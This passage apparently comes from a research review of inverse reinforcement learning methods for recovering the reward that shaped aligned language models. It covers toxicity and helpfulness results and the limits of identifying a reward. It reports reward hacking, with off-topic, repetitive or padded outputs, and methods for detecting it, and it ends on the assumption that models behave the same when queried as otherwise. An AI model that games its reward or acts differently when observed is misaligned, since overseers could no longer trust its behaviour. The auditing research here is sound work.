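The researchers had trained the models with a known toxicity classifier, so they could check the recovered reward. It separated toxic from non-toxic text by 1.3 standard deviations for a model with one billion parameters and 1.8 for one with eight billion. On helpfulness, it ranked about 73% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the original model on the recovered reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the classifier, but only with the estimate from the second batch or later. The first batch's estimate led to reward hacking, with completions that were off-topic, repetitive or incomplete.

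The uncertainty shrank with each batch, which *The Alignment Auditor* presents as evidence that the ambiguity was falling. That is true under the model's assumptions, but as in the glass example, uncertainty can also shrink around a wrong answer if the embeddings leave out something that matters.

*IR³* trains a network to pick out the aligned model's response from among several by the original model. In theory, this recovers the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response, plus an unknown constant for each prompt. The recovered reward can therefore rank responses to the same prompt, but not responses to different prompts without a further assumption. A softmax policy in general leaves the same ambiguity, with one number per state undetermined.

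Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in its results 0.89 is the maximum.) Models trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the originals, close to the 50% expected of identical models. *IR³* then splits the reward into simpler features to look for signs of hacking, such as padding or needless caveats. Finding these signs requires roughly 100 to 500 responses already known to exploit the reward, so the method is less useful against kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

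*Beyond Imitation* works from the trained model itself, so it requires more than black-box access. It proves that, under standard assumptions, learning to copy examples token by token is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. Near the solution, the error in the policy's distribution over states and actions bounds the error in the reward. The method is meant to improve the model through further training, so distinguishing between rewards that would lead to the same behaviour is less important.

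*The Alignment Auditor* comes closest to having what an active method would need. Its uncertainty about the reward rose with a text's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989), so an observer could use that uncertainty to choose the next prompt. Distance alone would be a poor guide, though, because responses to an unfamiliar prompt may not differ in any feature the observer cares about. Luckeciano Melo and colleagues (2024) use active selection for a related problem, deciding which preference comparisons to collect when training a reward model. All of this inference, for both language models and grid worlds, assumes that the policy behaves the same way when queried as it does otherwise.
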